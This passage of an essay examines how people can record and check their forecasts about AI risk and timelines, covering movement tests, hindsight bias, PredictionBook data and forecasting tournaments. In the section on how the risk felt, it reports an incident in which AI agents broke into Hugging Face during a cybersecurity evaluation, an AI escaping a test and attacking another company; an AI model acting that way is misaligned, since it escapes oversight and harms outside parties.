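| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, and the average movement is 3/16. Any other process that starts at 25% and ends in certainty has the same average, whether the information comes all at once or in a thousand small pieces.

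They then applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could update their probabilities at any time. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%, and about 64% of the forecasters moved too much. Excess movement seems to be partly a personal trait, because forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Among people who made many forecasts, the correlation between the two halves was 0.71. The researchers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better.

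Careless reporting could produce the same result, because an entry that is accidentally too high creates a rise and then a fall. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that the forecasters' reports would have needed random errors with a standard deviation of about 13 points around a credence of 50%, which they consider implausibly large. They may be right about geopolitical questions, but Christiano's 33%, 50% and 66% also have a standard deviation of about 13 points. If a person's answers on AI takeover scatter that widely around 50%, each new entry adds roughly 0.036 to the expected movement, and about seven entries would add as much movement as a rational person should expect over the whole life of the question.

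Augenblick and Rabin point out that such scatter may be random fluctuation in the belief itself rather than measurement error. If so, the person isn't updating rationally, and the test correctly detects this.

**A single log is nearly always too short to test.** A rational person who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.7, and reaching that takes around four full swings between 10% and 90%. For collections of logs, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when total movement is at least 3. The movement across Robins's four published estimates totals about 0.011, so reaching 3 would take some 270 logs like his, and they couldn't all be reactions to the same news.

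The test also misses some kinds of bad reasoning. Someone who starts from an absurd credence and then updates consistently will pass, at least until outcomes come in. So will someone who ignores a whole category of evidence. People can write entries irregularly, or only when they feel like it, without spoiling the comparison over the full record, as long as they add the final outcome. A log of p(doom) will rarely have that outcome.

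### Small news and big news

One cause of excess movement is that people misjudge how much a piece of news should change their beliefs. In the main experiment of *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), 500 people judged which of two equally likely states was true after seeing a clue with a stated reliability. If the clue is right 60% of the time, the correct credence in the state it points to is 60%. The experiment used 16 levels of reliability, including much weaker clues than earlier experiments had used.

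People overreacted to clues that were right less than about 64% of the time and underreacted to stronger ones. They treated the weakest clues as about twice as informative as they were, so a clue that should have moved them from 50% to 51% moved them to about 52%. On the curve the economists fitted to the answers, a clue that should move people to 90% moves them only to about 83%.

They found a similar pattern in betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and in the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news meant little, and too little when the outcome was near. Prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs, so the laboratory result is easier to interpret, but the market data suggest that professionals with money at stake make the same mistake.

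Most AI news, such as a new benchmark score, a disappointing product launch or an alarming anecdote, is weak evidence about questions that resolve years or decades from now. People who revise their probability after each item probably move too much. The swing toward longer timelines after GPT-5, which Robert Wiblin judged to be on trend, may be an example. When the evidence is strong, people are likely to move too little. Augenblick and colleagues also confirmed that people give too little weight to the *number* of signals, so someone could overreact to each month's news and still underreact to three years of news pointing the same way.

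How people misjudge new evidence also depends on the type of question. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026), participants underreacted to signals when they inferred an underlying state and overreacted to the same signals when they revised a forecast of a future outcome. If this carries over to AI, the same person could be too slow to conclude that progress has sped up and too quick to change their predicted date for AGI.

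### Why a series of medians can't be tested

None of these checks works on most published timelines. The movement test relies on credences having a fixed scale from 0 to 100%, which dates lack. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a person reports only the expected value of some quantity, then *any* sequence of reports can be very likely for a rational person under some assumptions about the world. An expected value that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times looks irrational if the outcome must be 0 or 1. If the outcome could be plus or minus ten billion, each bounce could be a tiny correction after an unlikely but enormous result fails to happen.

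Their proof concerns expected values, but the AI Futures Project lists medians for Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Medians have the same gap, because a median doesn't show how wide the distribution around it is. They are also worse in one respect, because a rational person's median can drift predictably while their expected value can't.

With a constant hazard, AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. If a forecaster's median at the start of 2026 is five years away, that yearly chance is about 13%. If AGI doesn't arrive during 2026 and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median at the start of 2027 is still five years away.

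| Start of | Median | Credence that AGI arrives by the start of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2031 | 50% |
| 2027 | 2032 | 43% |
| 2028 | 2033 | 34% |
| 2029 | 2034 | 24% |
| 2030 | 2035 | 13% |

The forecaster in the right-hand column updates rationally, even though their median date moves a year later with each year that passes, as it would for someone who always says that AGI is five years off and never admits a mistake. After two years without AGI, their credence that it will arrive by the original date has dropped from 50% to 34%, as it should. The drop was predictable, since each year had an 87% chance of bringing one, but the 13% chance of a jump to 100% exactly offsets it, so the expected credence doesn't change. The expected median does change. Averaged over both possibilities, it moves later by a little more than three months in the first year, and the forecaster can know this in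 advance.

So whether a median slips or stays put isn't, by itself, evidence of how good the forecasting is. If this forecaster still says 2031 at the start of 2028, the implied yearly chance has risen from 13% to about 21%, and there should be a reason for the increase. Somebody who expects AGI at the end of a well-understood trend, with little spread around the date, would have no reason to let the median slip. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from late 2022 to the start of 2025, but the unchanged date alone doesn't show whether he was following a trend that held or growing more confident about the near future.

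A single log can mislead even if its numbers are right. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, the forecaster in the table will have total movement of about 0.05 against an uncertainty reduction of 0.25, which looks like stubbornness. Augenblick and Rabin make the same point with a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe, which is equally likely every day. An observer's credence in his victory rises slightly with each day without a gaffe, and if he wins, it reaches 100% with hardly any movement. That is partly why they require a minimum amount of movement before anyone runs the test.

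### What to write down

Timeline forecasts can be checked if forecasters record credences for fixed dates and keep recording them for the old dates after the median moves. A change from "50% by 2031" to "34% by 2031" can be checked against both the 1/*x* bound and the movement test, but a change in the median from 2031 to 2033 can't be checked against either. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 15% to just under 30%. A consistent forecaster at 15% should have given at most about a 50% chance of later reaching the higher figure. A forecaster who prefers to publish an expected date can also record its variance. Expected movement in the date then equals the expected fall in variance, so the movement test still works.

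An entry should also include what the person expects to think next. For example, "AGI by the end of 2035: 20%. I think it's 60% likely that next year's models will manage month-long tasks. If they do, I expect to be at 30%, and if they don't, at 5%." These numbers are consistent because 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. If models do manage month-long tasks and the person goes to 50%, they know they misjudged either the importance of the result or their own reaction to it. Carlsmith missed this check in 2021.

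When the method changes, the log needs an extra line showing what the new method would have given on the old evidence. For Robins, that line would show 15.5%, so the rise from 3.38% to 15.5% is a correction and the rise from 15.5% to 17.42% is the response to a year of news. The 1/*x* bound for the second rise is 89%, so it is unsurprising.

Carlsmith worries that people will misuse these rules, on themselves as well as on others. In a dialogue he made up, one character badgers another for the probability that the next US president will be a potato. The second character says one in 10⁵⁰, thinks again, and says one in 10⁴⁰. The first replies that a good Bayesian would have given less than a one in a billion chance of ever making such a revision. The arithmetic is correct, but the complaint is silly because neither number came from a careful calculation.

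Carlsmith considers a person who once gave Thorstad's number but, after seeing AI systems deceive people or laboratories run without staff, feels that 20% is about right. They might choose a much lower number because 20% is a million times their old estimate and they can't have seen evidence that strong. Carlsmith thinks they should go to 20% if the evidence supports it, because the most likely explanation is that their old number was far too low. He also questions his own update. In 2021 his estimate of the risk was 5%, and basic probability implied at most a 50% chance that it would later more than double. It soon did, and he isn't sure he had received enough evidence in between to justify the increase.

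He does see one legitimate use for the old number. It may have been based on a reason the person has since forgotten, which is worth looking for before dropping the estimate.

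## What a dated record does for memory and shifting standards

People who have forgotten the reason for an old probability estimate need to know what the estimate was to recover that reason. Because of hindsight bias, they often misremember the estimate. The classic evidence for this bias comes from students who forecast the results of Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union.

### Remembered probabilities

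In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974, published in a journal the following year), Fischhoff and Beyth gave students at two Israeli universities fifteen possible outcomes of an upcoming trip by Nixon and asked how likely each one was. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. The students didn't know their memory would be tested. Weeks or months later, the researchers gave them the same list in a different order and asked them to recall their original probabilities. If they had forgotten one, they had to give the probability they would have given before the trip. Finally, they said which events they believed had happened.

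For events they thought had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% among those who waited two weeks and 84% among those who waited three to six months, a borderline statistically significant difference. For events they thought hadn't happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance.

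Across all events, the students typically remembered a 50% forecast as about 53%. The distortion shows up only after separating the events by believed outcome. On the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted, students remembered a 50% forecast as about 73% if they believed the event had happened and about 39% if not. Some points on those lines are based on five or fewer answers, so the values are rough.

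The distortion removed most of the big surprises. Of the events they had originally given a probability of zero, the students believed 10% had happened. Of the events they remembered giving less than 30%, they believed hardly any had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth worry that someone who gave an event 30% and remembers 50% may decide to prepare better for 50% events, and the next 30% event will surprise them again.

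Later research suggests that the average effect of hindsight bias is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which is about the same size on a common scale. When two groups are compared, a difference of 0.39 means that the typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reproduced the effect in a single experiment, both by comparing people with their own earlier answers and by comparing them with people who didn't know the outcome.

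People's memories of their past p(doom) can drift towards their current opinion while the question is still open, even though nobody will ever look back on human extinction. For *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (2005), Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues surveyed a national sample of Americans in late 2001 and again a year later. According to Medical News Today's *Emotions continue to influence Americans' reaction to 9/11* (2005), people in 2002 thought future attacks were less likely than they had the year before, and they remembered having been more optimistic in 2001 than they were. They largely failed to notice that they had changed their minds.

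In November 2001, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues asked 973 Americans for the probability of events such as being injured in a terrorist attack within the next 12 months (*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, 2003). These judgments resemble a p(doom) with a deadline. Someone who lowers their p(doom) from 20% to 10% over a couple of years could come to believe that they had been at about 12% all along.

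### Whether writing it down removes the bias

Knowing about hindsight bias gives people little protection from it. A chapter the CIA (1999) published for its analysts describes an experiment in which psychologists briefed people on the bias and told them to compensate for it, but the participants couldn't. Blank et al. conclude that warnings have had only limited success. *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing* reports that full information combined with repeated testing did not reduce the bias. In the terrorism study, an intensive procedure for removing it also failed.

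People also misremember how confident they were in their own abilities. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people remembered their confidence before a task as closer to their actual performance than it had been. Training them to judge their own thinking did not change this. Keeping a log may teach people to be careful about probabilities, but there is little reason to think it would teach them to remember old ones.

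Simply stating a forecast may not help much either. Fischhoff and Beyth asked 64 students who had made no forecasts what they would have predicted before the trips. These students seemed about as biased as those who had made forecasts, although the comparison was less precise because the researchers had to estimate the non-forecasters' original opinions from other people's. An experiment with general-knowledge questions, which the CIA chapter also describes, was a little more encouraging. People exaggerated what they had known about questions they had answered before, but less than they did for questions that were new to them.

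Giving reasons seems to help more. *Hindsight bias* (Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues, 1988) found that people remembered their own answers with less bias if they had given a reason for each at the time. *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective* (Davies, 1987) reports reducing the bias by helping people recover the point of view they had before the outcome. Both results favour a log with a sentence or two of reasoning beside each number, and Eli Lifland might have been able to explain his lost revisions if he had kept one.

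A person with a written record can look up their earlier estimate, so they don't have to rely on a biased memory of it. But they still read the rest of the entry knowing what came next. Another experiment in the CIA chapter gave people a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%, even though they were supposed to use only what someone could have known beforehand. The ending they had read also affected which facts in the account they considered relevant.

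The same could happen to the notes in a belief log. Suppose someone wrote in 2024 that AI agents were improving quickly but kept making silly mistakes, and gave a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2026. Once they know the outcome, whichever observation fits it may look like the obvious clue, and the other may look trivial. If the milestone arrives, the log proves that they said 20%, but they may still feel that anyone sensible would have said 60% and blame themselves or others for missing it. The CIA chapter suggests asking, "If the opposite outcome had occurred, would I have been surprised?", but claims only that the question may help.

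The chapter also shows how rarely people can check such memories. Its author wanted to test whether intelligence analysts misremember their forecasts, but CIA estimates seldom gave numerical probabilities and often left it unclear whether an event had happened. He eventually found several analysts who had given numbers on two subjects with clear outcomes. Their recollections tended to support the earlier experiments, though he admits the results weren't clear-cut.

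### What the milestone meant

Even a perfectly preserved probability is misleading if the words describing the event have changed their meaning. Fischhoff and Beyth found this problem with events far simpler than AGI. When their final questionnaire asked students what they believed had happened, the students often disagreed with one another and with reliable press reports. If people can't agree on whether something happened during a presidential visit in the past few weeks, they are unlikely to agree on whether a gradually improving technology has become "generally intelligent".

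People often raise their standards for AI as systems meet them. Carlsmith mentions the habit of deciding that something "isn't real AI if you can actually do it", though he thinks the habit is fading. People can also lower their standards, as Kokotajlo did with his requirement for an Automated Coder when a new model impressed him.

A few years before 2023, Carlsmith and a colleague built a simple model of AI timelines that included a "wake-up", the point at which the world realises what is happening with AI and starts taking it seriously. He thinks that if they could have seen 2023, they would have said that was the wake-up. But he adds that the world still has a lot of waking up to do, so some later event might fit better. If they had written down what would count, such as a certain number of government inquiries or a treaty negotiation, he could check. Without that record, he is guessing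 what his past self would have said, a task that Fischhoff and Beyth's 64 students did badly.

A written definition mostly solves this problem, especially if it includes a few examples of what would and wouldn't count. Without examples, people could easily disagree about what "virtually" means in "as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Lifland's series, which splices together forecasts of different milestones, would be much easier to read if every entry had come with such a definition. If the old definition turns out to be a bad one, the person can write a better one and forecast both for a while.

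### How the risk felt

How a person feels about a risk can drift while their number and definition stay the same. Two people who say 10% may mean very different things by it if one lies awake at night and the other hardly thinks about it. The same applies to one person in different years.

Carlsmith says that "we get used to stuff fast". He imagines someone at home watching an AI system pass a two-hour coding interview in four minutes. The prospect would have scared them a few years earlier. Now it seems to them that this can't be the scary thing they had in mind, since it is happening in the real world and they still have back pain. He thinks they may not have learned anything reassuring, and the advance may just have become part of ordinary life.

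*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who works for an organisation focused on AI safety. They had put their p(doom) at 5 to 15% "in a kind of emotional vibes way". They took AI seriously but didn't really believe the wilder scenarios would happen, and had scoffed at the idea that an AI under evaluation in a lab might decide to break out. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the writer concluded that they had been wrong to dismiss the more extreme fears.

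The post doesn't give an updated probability. The writer now thinks that serious loss of control is the default path unless society responds, but also that society or some outside event will probably knock AI off that path. If they think there is an 80% chance of leaving the path, and a 70% chance of losing control otherwise, the overall probability of losing control is 14%, which is within their old range. If they think the chance of leaving the path is only 55%, the overall probability is over 30%. A reader therefore can't tell whether the attack changed the writer's probability or only made the old one frightening.

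The writer's account of their earlier feelings also relies on memory. They remember being frightened by a pessimistic essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2022, growing steadily less impressed by such arguments, and then being shaken by the attack. This may all be accurate, and they don't claim to have seen the attack coming, as someone with ordinary hindsight bias would. But people who have just changed their minds may exaggerate how sceptical they used to be. A few dated entries would show how far the writer's views moved.

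The fear may fade, if other near misses are a guide. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* used a field study and two laboratory experiments to examine reactions to terrorist attacks that nearly succeeded. It found that people's sense of the risk declined over time, partly because they came to think the attacks had been less close to succeeding. In a year or two, the same writer may see the Hugging Face attack as a strange incident that did little harm.

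People could notice their standards shifting by recording which events would alarm them and what they would do about it. In 2025 someone might have written: "5 to 15%. I'd be really frightened if an AI escaped from a test and attacked another company, because I don't think models want anything badly enough to do that." After the attack, they could compare their reaction with the note, and after two calm years they could read why the attack had seemed so serious.

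None of these studies tested such notes, though the result on giving reasons supports them indirectly. Trying to recapture the old feeling looks less promising. According to Medical News Today, reliving the emotions of September 2001 didn't reduce hindsight bias. People whom the researchers made more fearful remembered being more pessimistic, and those they made angrier remembered being more optimistic. Someone who rereads an alarming entry while already frightened will probably remember being frightened when they wrote it, so the list of events is more useful than a description of the mood.

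### When the later calm is correct

An earlier fear may have been a mistake, so a person who stays calm despite an alarm note has not necessarily broken a promise. Carlsmith accepts this possibility, since he thinks a calmer future self deserves as much trust as a more worried one. He uses chess as an example of an achievement that sometimes turns out to be weaker evidence than people expected. Someone who believed that only a general intellect could beat humans at chess would have been right to be alarmed by a winning machine. When the machine won and could do nothing else, they were right to calm down.

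The Americans who worried less about terrorism in 2002 may also have been right to do so. They had lived through another year without an attack like those of September 2001, and Fischhoff and colleagues found that their judgments changed in ways consistent with their reported experiences. But they wrongly believed they had been equally calm in 2001. A log would have corrected that memory, though it would not have shown whether the 2001 or the 2002 estimate was better.

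The reasons in the log are more helpful than the feelings for deciding between the two standards. Suppose someone wrote in 2021 that an AI passing coding interviews would alarm them because it could soon do a programmer's job without supervision. When models passed the interviews in 2023 but still needed constant help with real projects, it was reasonable to worry less. By the end of 2025, many programmers were leaving AI agents alone with real projects. The original reason for alarm then applied, and someone who stayed calm only because they had grown used to AI had missed it.

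The same test works in the other direction. The writer of the September post had a specific reason for dismissing the extreme scenarios, and the attack contradicted it, so their new worry has some basis. They also admit that the vividness of the incident affected them, and that much of what they learned from it had already been obvious to many people in AI safety. Someone who already expected AI agents to behave this way had much less reason to change their probability, however frightening the news.

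### Getting stuck on an old number

The record can also make it harder to think freshly. Fischhoff and Beyth explain their result partly by anchoring, in which people start from one value and adjust too little. The students in their experiment started from their current beliefs, and so remembered their old forecasts as closer to those beliefs than they had been. Someone who opens a log before making a new estimate starts from the old forecast instead, and may stay too close to it.

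People's earlier answers do seem to influence their later ones. Salmen and colleagues asked for three successive judgments about the same scenarios, and they attribute part of the pattern they found to answers consolidating over time. Scott Alexander suspects he is over-attached to his p(doom) of 20%, which would be the same problem in a real forecast. Not keeping a log doesn't remove the problem. The Nixon students' remembered forecasts followed their original ones closely overall, so most people already have an old number in mind, and a log at least ensures it's the one they gave.

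Anchoring also doesn't seem to be the most common failing among forecasters, since most of Augenblick and Rabin's volunteers revised their forecasts too much. But their questions resolved fairly soon and came with regular news. Someone asked for their p(doom) twice a year, with no outcome to correct them, can more easily repeat their usual answer.

One precaution is to write the new number and the reasons for it before looking at the old entry, and to explain any difference afterwards. Benjamin Congdon did something similar by hiding his old percentages. He rarely noticed any bias, but it could have affected him without his noticing. Hiding the old number works best for someone with dozens of questions, who will have forgotten most of the answers. Few people forget their own p(doom), especially if a website lists it next to their name. It probably helps them more to split the estimate into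 parts, as with Marta's 10%, and multiply the parts only at the end.

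## Whether keeping a log improves later judgment

Someone can remember their old forecasts perfectly and still make bad new ones. Most of the evidence on whether logging improves forecasting concerns elections, wars and people's own lives, because few AI forecasts have resolved. The data closest to personal belief logging come from PredictionBook, the website where Gwern kept his log.

### The PredictionBook records

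The site's records contain 47,548 predictions by 1,846 users on 14,033 questions. A third of the users made only one prediction, and 76 users made 68% of the total.

| Predictions made | Users | Average Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 615 | 0.245 | 47.8% |
| 2–4 | 545 | 0.228 | 38.8% |
| 5–10 | 258 | 0.212 | 31.2% |
| 11–25 | 182 | 0.190 | 22.2% |
| 26–100 | 170 | 0.167 | 11.2% |
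| Over 100 | 76 | 0.153 | 5.6% |

Always answering 50% scores 0.25, which the one-time users barely beat. Overconfidence here is how far a group should have moved its predictions towards 50% to get its best score. A 90% prediction from a one-time user should have been about 71%, and one from a heavy user about 88%.

Overconfidence explains only part of the difference. If every group had corrected for it, the one-time users would have scored 0.220 and the heaviest users 0.152, which leaves about three quarters of the gap. The heavy users must also have known more about what they predicted, or picked easier questions.

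The table would look the same if nobody learned anything, as long as people who were already good at forecasting enjoyed it and stayed, while people whose 90% predictions kept failing lost interest, as Yudkowsky had expected. So it doesn't show that the one-time users would have reached 0.153 if they had kept going.

Early scores suggest that this happened. Users who eventually made at least 50 predictions averaged 0.159 on their first ten, while users who stopped after five to ten averaged 0.212. Both groups had had about the same amount of practice on the site by then.

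The same people show little learning over time. Users with more than 100 predictions averaged 0.153 on their first 50 and 0.156 on their last 50, and their overconfidence rose from 7.0% to 7.9%. The later questions seem to have been harder, since the average for everyone who answered the same questions also got worse, from 0.147 to 0.156. Compared with that average, the heavy users improved by 0.006. Even if this improvement is real learning, it is only about a fifteenth of the gap between them and the one-time users.

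This check could have missed some learning. Many of the users' first 50 predictions hadn't resolved when they made their last 50, so they couldn't yet have learned from those results. Some users had probably also practised elsewhere. One regular forecaster thought their predictions became decent only after about 100 questions had resolved, which could take several hundred entries. Someone else suggested that most of the lessons come within the first ten, but there is little support for that in the data. Users with at least 50 predictions improved from 0.159 on their first ten to 0.153 on the next forty, and about half of that improvement also appeared among everyone who answered the same questions.

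PredictionBook contains few logs of repeated credences on one question. Users revised earlier predictions 9,230 times, and three people made half of those revisions. Revising had no overall link with better scores, but the behaviour of three people is weak evidence about anyone else.

Published track records have the same selection problem. In Cold Takes' *Track records for those who have made lots of predictions*, Holden Karnofsky lists Scott Alexander and Gwern among the few individuals with good ones. Their records are a reason to listen to them, but don't show that either would forecast worse without a log. Karnofsky also considers PredictionBook's users well calibrated in aggregate, except when they are very confident, but he wouldn't trust a particular user on that basis because he suspects a wisdom-of-crowds effect. The aggregate result also mostly reflects the 76 heavy users, who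 were much better calibrated than the rest.

### What the tournament experiments varied

Randomly assigning people to different conditions avoids the selection problem. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that included Philip Tetlock, did this in a 2011–2015 forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, in which volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

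In the first year, each volunteer received either no training, training in imagining scenarios, or training in probability. Each also worked either alone, alone with access to others' forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market. The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

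The tournament added up the squared errors on every possible answer, so always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scored 0.5 instead of 0.25. Among people who worked alone in the first year, those with probability training scored 0.40 on forecasts made in the first week of a question, and those without scored 0.44. For forecasts made in the last week, the scores were 0.29 and 0.31. The gain was modest, but it came from less than an hour of training and lasted the whole forecasting season.

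These volunteers all kept a log, in effect, because the project's website stored and scored their probabilities. A leaderboard also showed each person how they compared with the best. The untrained group had all of this too, so the experiment could measure what training added to logging with feedback, but not whether logging itself helped.

Mellers and colleagues also credit "tracking", which means grouping people by ability. The project put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, the superforecasters, into elite teams for the second year. They scored 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last, compared with 0.42 and 0.24 for trained people working alone. They made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.4 for people working alone. But they got the teams and the title at the same time and worked much harder, so the effect of frequent recording can't be separated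 from the other differences.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts from three years of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Untrained people working alone were 64.9% sure, on average, of the outcome they thought most likely, and were right 60.7% of the time. Their overconfidence was 4.3 percentage points after rounding, and an hour of training cut it to 2.0. Training raised the share of correct forecasts by less than a point, so most of the benefit came from people becoming less confident.

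People could in principle learn the same lesson from a log. But untrained forecasters in the tournament had regular feedback and were still overconfident. They saw their Brier scores and their rank, and neither shows whether a person is overconfident or badly informed. A calibration chart like Fatebook's does show the difference, so a private log may give more useful feedback on this point than the tournament did. The experiment didn't compare the two kinds of feedback.

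Two older laboratory studies described by Moore and colleagues come closer to practice with feedback. One gave people 45 minutes of calibration training followed by 22 hour-long test sessions, and the other used six two-hour sessions. Both helped, but the benefits faded over time and carried over poorly to other tasks. Calibration games use the same kind of practice. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes one that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Ajeya Cotra worked, had developers build for its staff and then made public. A player can answer and check dozens of questions in an evening, while someone who logs only yearly predictions waits a year for each result.

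The Good Judgment Project later compared returning volunteers with new ones over all four years. Training improved scores by 6 to 12% each year, but having taken part in an earlier year made no significant difference. This is probably the closest thing to a comparison between people with and without a year of scored logging, but selection complicates it. Volunteers chose whether to return, which should have kept the keener ones, but the project also moved its best performers out of the returning group and into elite teams.

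In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts explained by comparison with similar past events tended to score better, and those whose explanations mentioned post-mortems tended to score worse. People usually write a post-mortem after a bad forecast, so the bad score comes first, and the researchers didn't conclude that reviewing mistakes is harmful. A study that compared people who review their logs with people who don't could make reviewing look harmful for the same reason.

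Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, attribute the project's success to training, incentives for rigorous thinking, elite teams and better ways of combining forecasts. All four required recorded predictions, since nobody could have trained or ranked the forecasters, or combined their forecasts, without a record. That is a good argument for organisations to keep logs, but a person with a spreadsheet at home gets none of the four.

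### Small and frequent revisions

Belief logs show how often someone revises and by how much. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) tested whether these habits predict accuracy in 515 tournament forecasters who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured the person's habits on one half and compared them with accuracy on the other.

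On the same scale, where a 50% forecast scores 0.5, people who made small, frequent revisions averaged 0.292, and people who made large, infrequent ones averaged 0.432. The typical forecaster made only two forecasts per question, including the first, and changed their probability by about 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters made about five forecasts and changed theirs by 11 points at a time. An earlier analysis of the tournament, *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), also found that accurate forecasters revised more often and deliberated longer.

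Making small revisions and revising often seem to work differently. People who made small revisions were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct later. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than others but became more accurate than them as the question went on. They also logged in more and clicked on more links to news stories. Someone who revises after reading something new may improve because of the reading, so a calendar reminder to revise wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

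Atanasov and colleagues warn against telling people to make smaller revisions. They recalculated each person's final forecasts as if every revision had been 30% smaller, which worsened scores by up to 4%. Making revisions 20 to 30% larger improved scores by about 0.3%. Around 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

This seems to conflict with the same paper's finding that credences move too much for all forecasters except those who made small revisions. Both can be true because the recalculation scored only the last forecast on each question. A forecaster can swing back and forth for weeks and still end with a probability that has moved less than the evidence warranted.

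Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly worse accuracy. Someone who copies last quarter's p(doom) into a new row adds an entry but may not have reconsidered the question. However, the association disappeared in some versions of the analysis, and keeping the same number can be right when there is no news on a question.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI timelines. The tournament's questions stayed open for a median of 81 days, and most of the news about them arrived gradually. Atanasov and colleagues say the results may not hold where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, which release a few very informative results. AI may be more like drug trials, since a single model release moved several forecasters' dates by a year or more in early 2026.

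### How little feedback AI forecasts give

Tournament volunteers could check their judgment against more than a hundred questions a year. People who log their p(doom) get no usable results, and people who log timelines get very few. Kokotajlo's series of AGI medians has more than a dozen entries, but they all forecast the same event, which hasn't happened yet, so together they will eventually provide about one result.

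Logging predictions about nearer milestones helps, though slowly. Suppose someone makes four predictions a year about benchmarks and product releases, each with a probability of 80%, and has 20 results after five years. A calibrated person would expect 16 to come true, but anything from 13 to 19 would be unremarkable. Someone whose 80% predictions come true only 70% of the time would usually get a result in the same range. The results also aren't independent, because one unexpectedly good or bad year for AI would push most of them in the same direction.

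In the PredictionBook records, the further off an event was, the more users overestimated its chance of happening. They may have been reluctant to give very low probabilities to events that sounded plausible. Someone forecasting AI could take this as a reason to lower their long-range probabilities. But only 1,369 of the site's predictions looked more than five years ahead, and doing so would have been a mistake for some people in AI, such as Cotra, whose 2020 forecast now looks too slow.

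### Scoring by proxy

Forecasters can check the nearer-term claims their AGI forecasts depend on before AGI arrives. Cotra's 2020 report is a good example because she published the components of her estimate as well as the result. She combined an estimate of the computation that transformative AI would need with forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed.

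In 2025 John Crox graded researcher Tom Davidson's later version of this model against data from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends. Astral Codex Ten also applied most of the results to Cotra's forecast. The figures are yearly growth factors. The computation forecast in the second row is the total divided by algorithmic progress.

| Component | Cotra's forecast | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|
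| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Computation used in training | About 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Both together | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Growth of 10.7x a year instead of 3.6x compounds to a gap of about 230x over five years. Roughly three quarters of the yearly gap, on a log scale, comes from algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year instead of the 30% Cotra assumed. She was fairly close on spending and hardware prices. Crox also found that companies had lengthened their training runs, which neither model included.

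Her notes on algorithmic progress help trace the error further back. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper about image recognition, which found that matching a 2012 model's performance took 44 times less computation seven years later, an improvement of about 1.7× a year. She then lowered the rate because she thought progress on a transformative AI would be slower than progress on a simple benchmark that many researchers could directly optimise. Later research suggested the opposite, since most of the easy improvements on the old task had already been made, while frontier AI had much more room to improve. So her starting figure was too low, and lowering it further accounts for about a third of the error on this component.

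Someone who had recorded only "median 2050" could not have learned any of this. They might have concluded that they were too sceptical about AI in general, even though Cotra had been nearly right about the enormous growth in spending. Her record also helped critics before the data arrived. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited her remark about how little time she had spent on algorithmic progress as a reason to distrust her numbers. Nostalgebraist mainly criticised a different assumption, about hardware, but the point about algorithmic progress turned out to matter much more.

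When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that the new date matches current opinion, but that doesn't show the date is correct. The grading checked how fast the inputs grew, not whether Cotra was right about how much computation AGI needs, which will remain unknown until someone builds it. Her guesses about that ranged so widely that the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and Astral Codex Ten leaves open whether her method worked or she was lucky.

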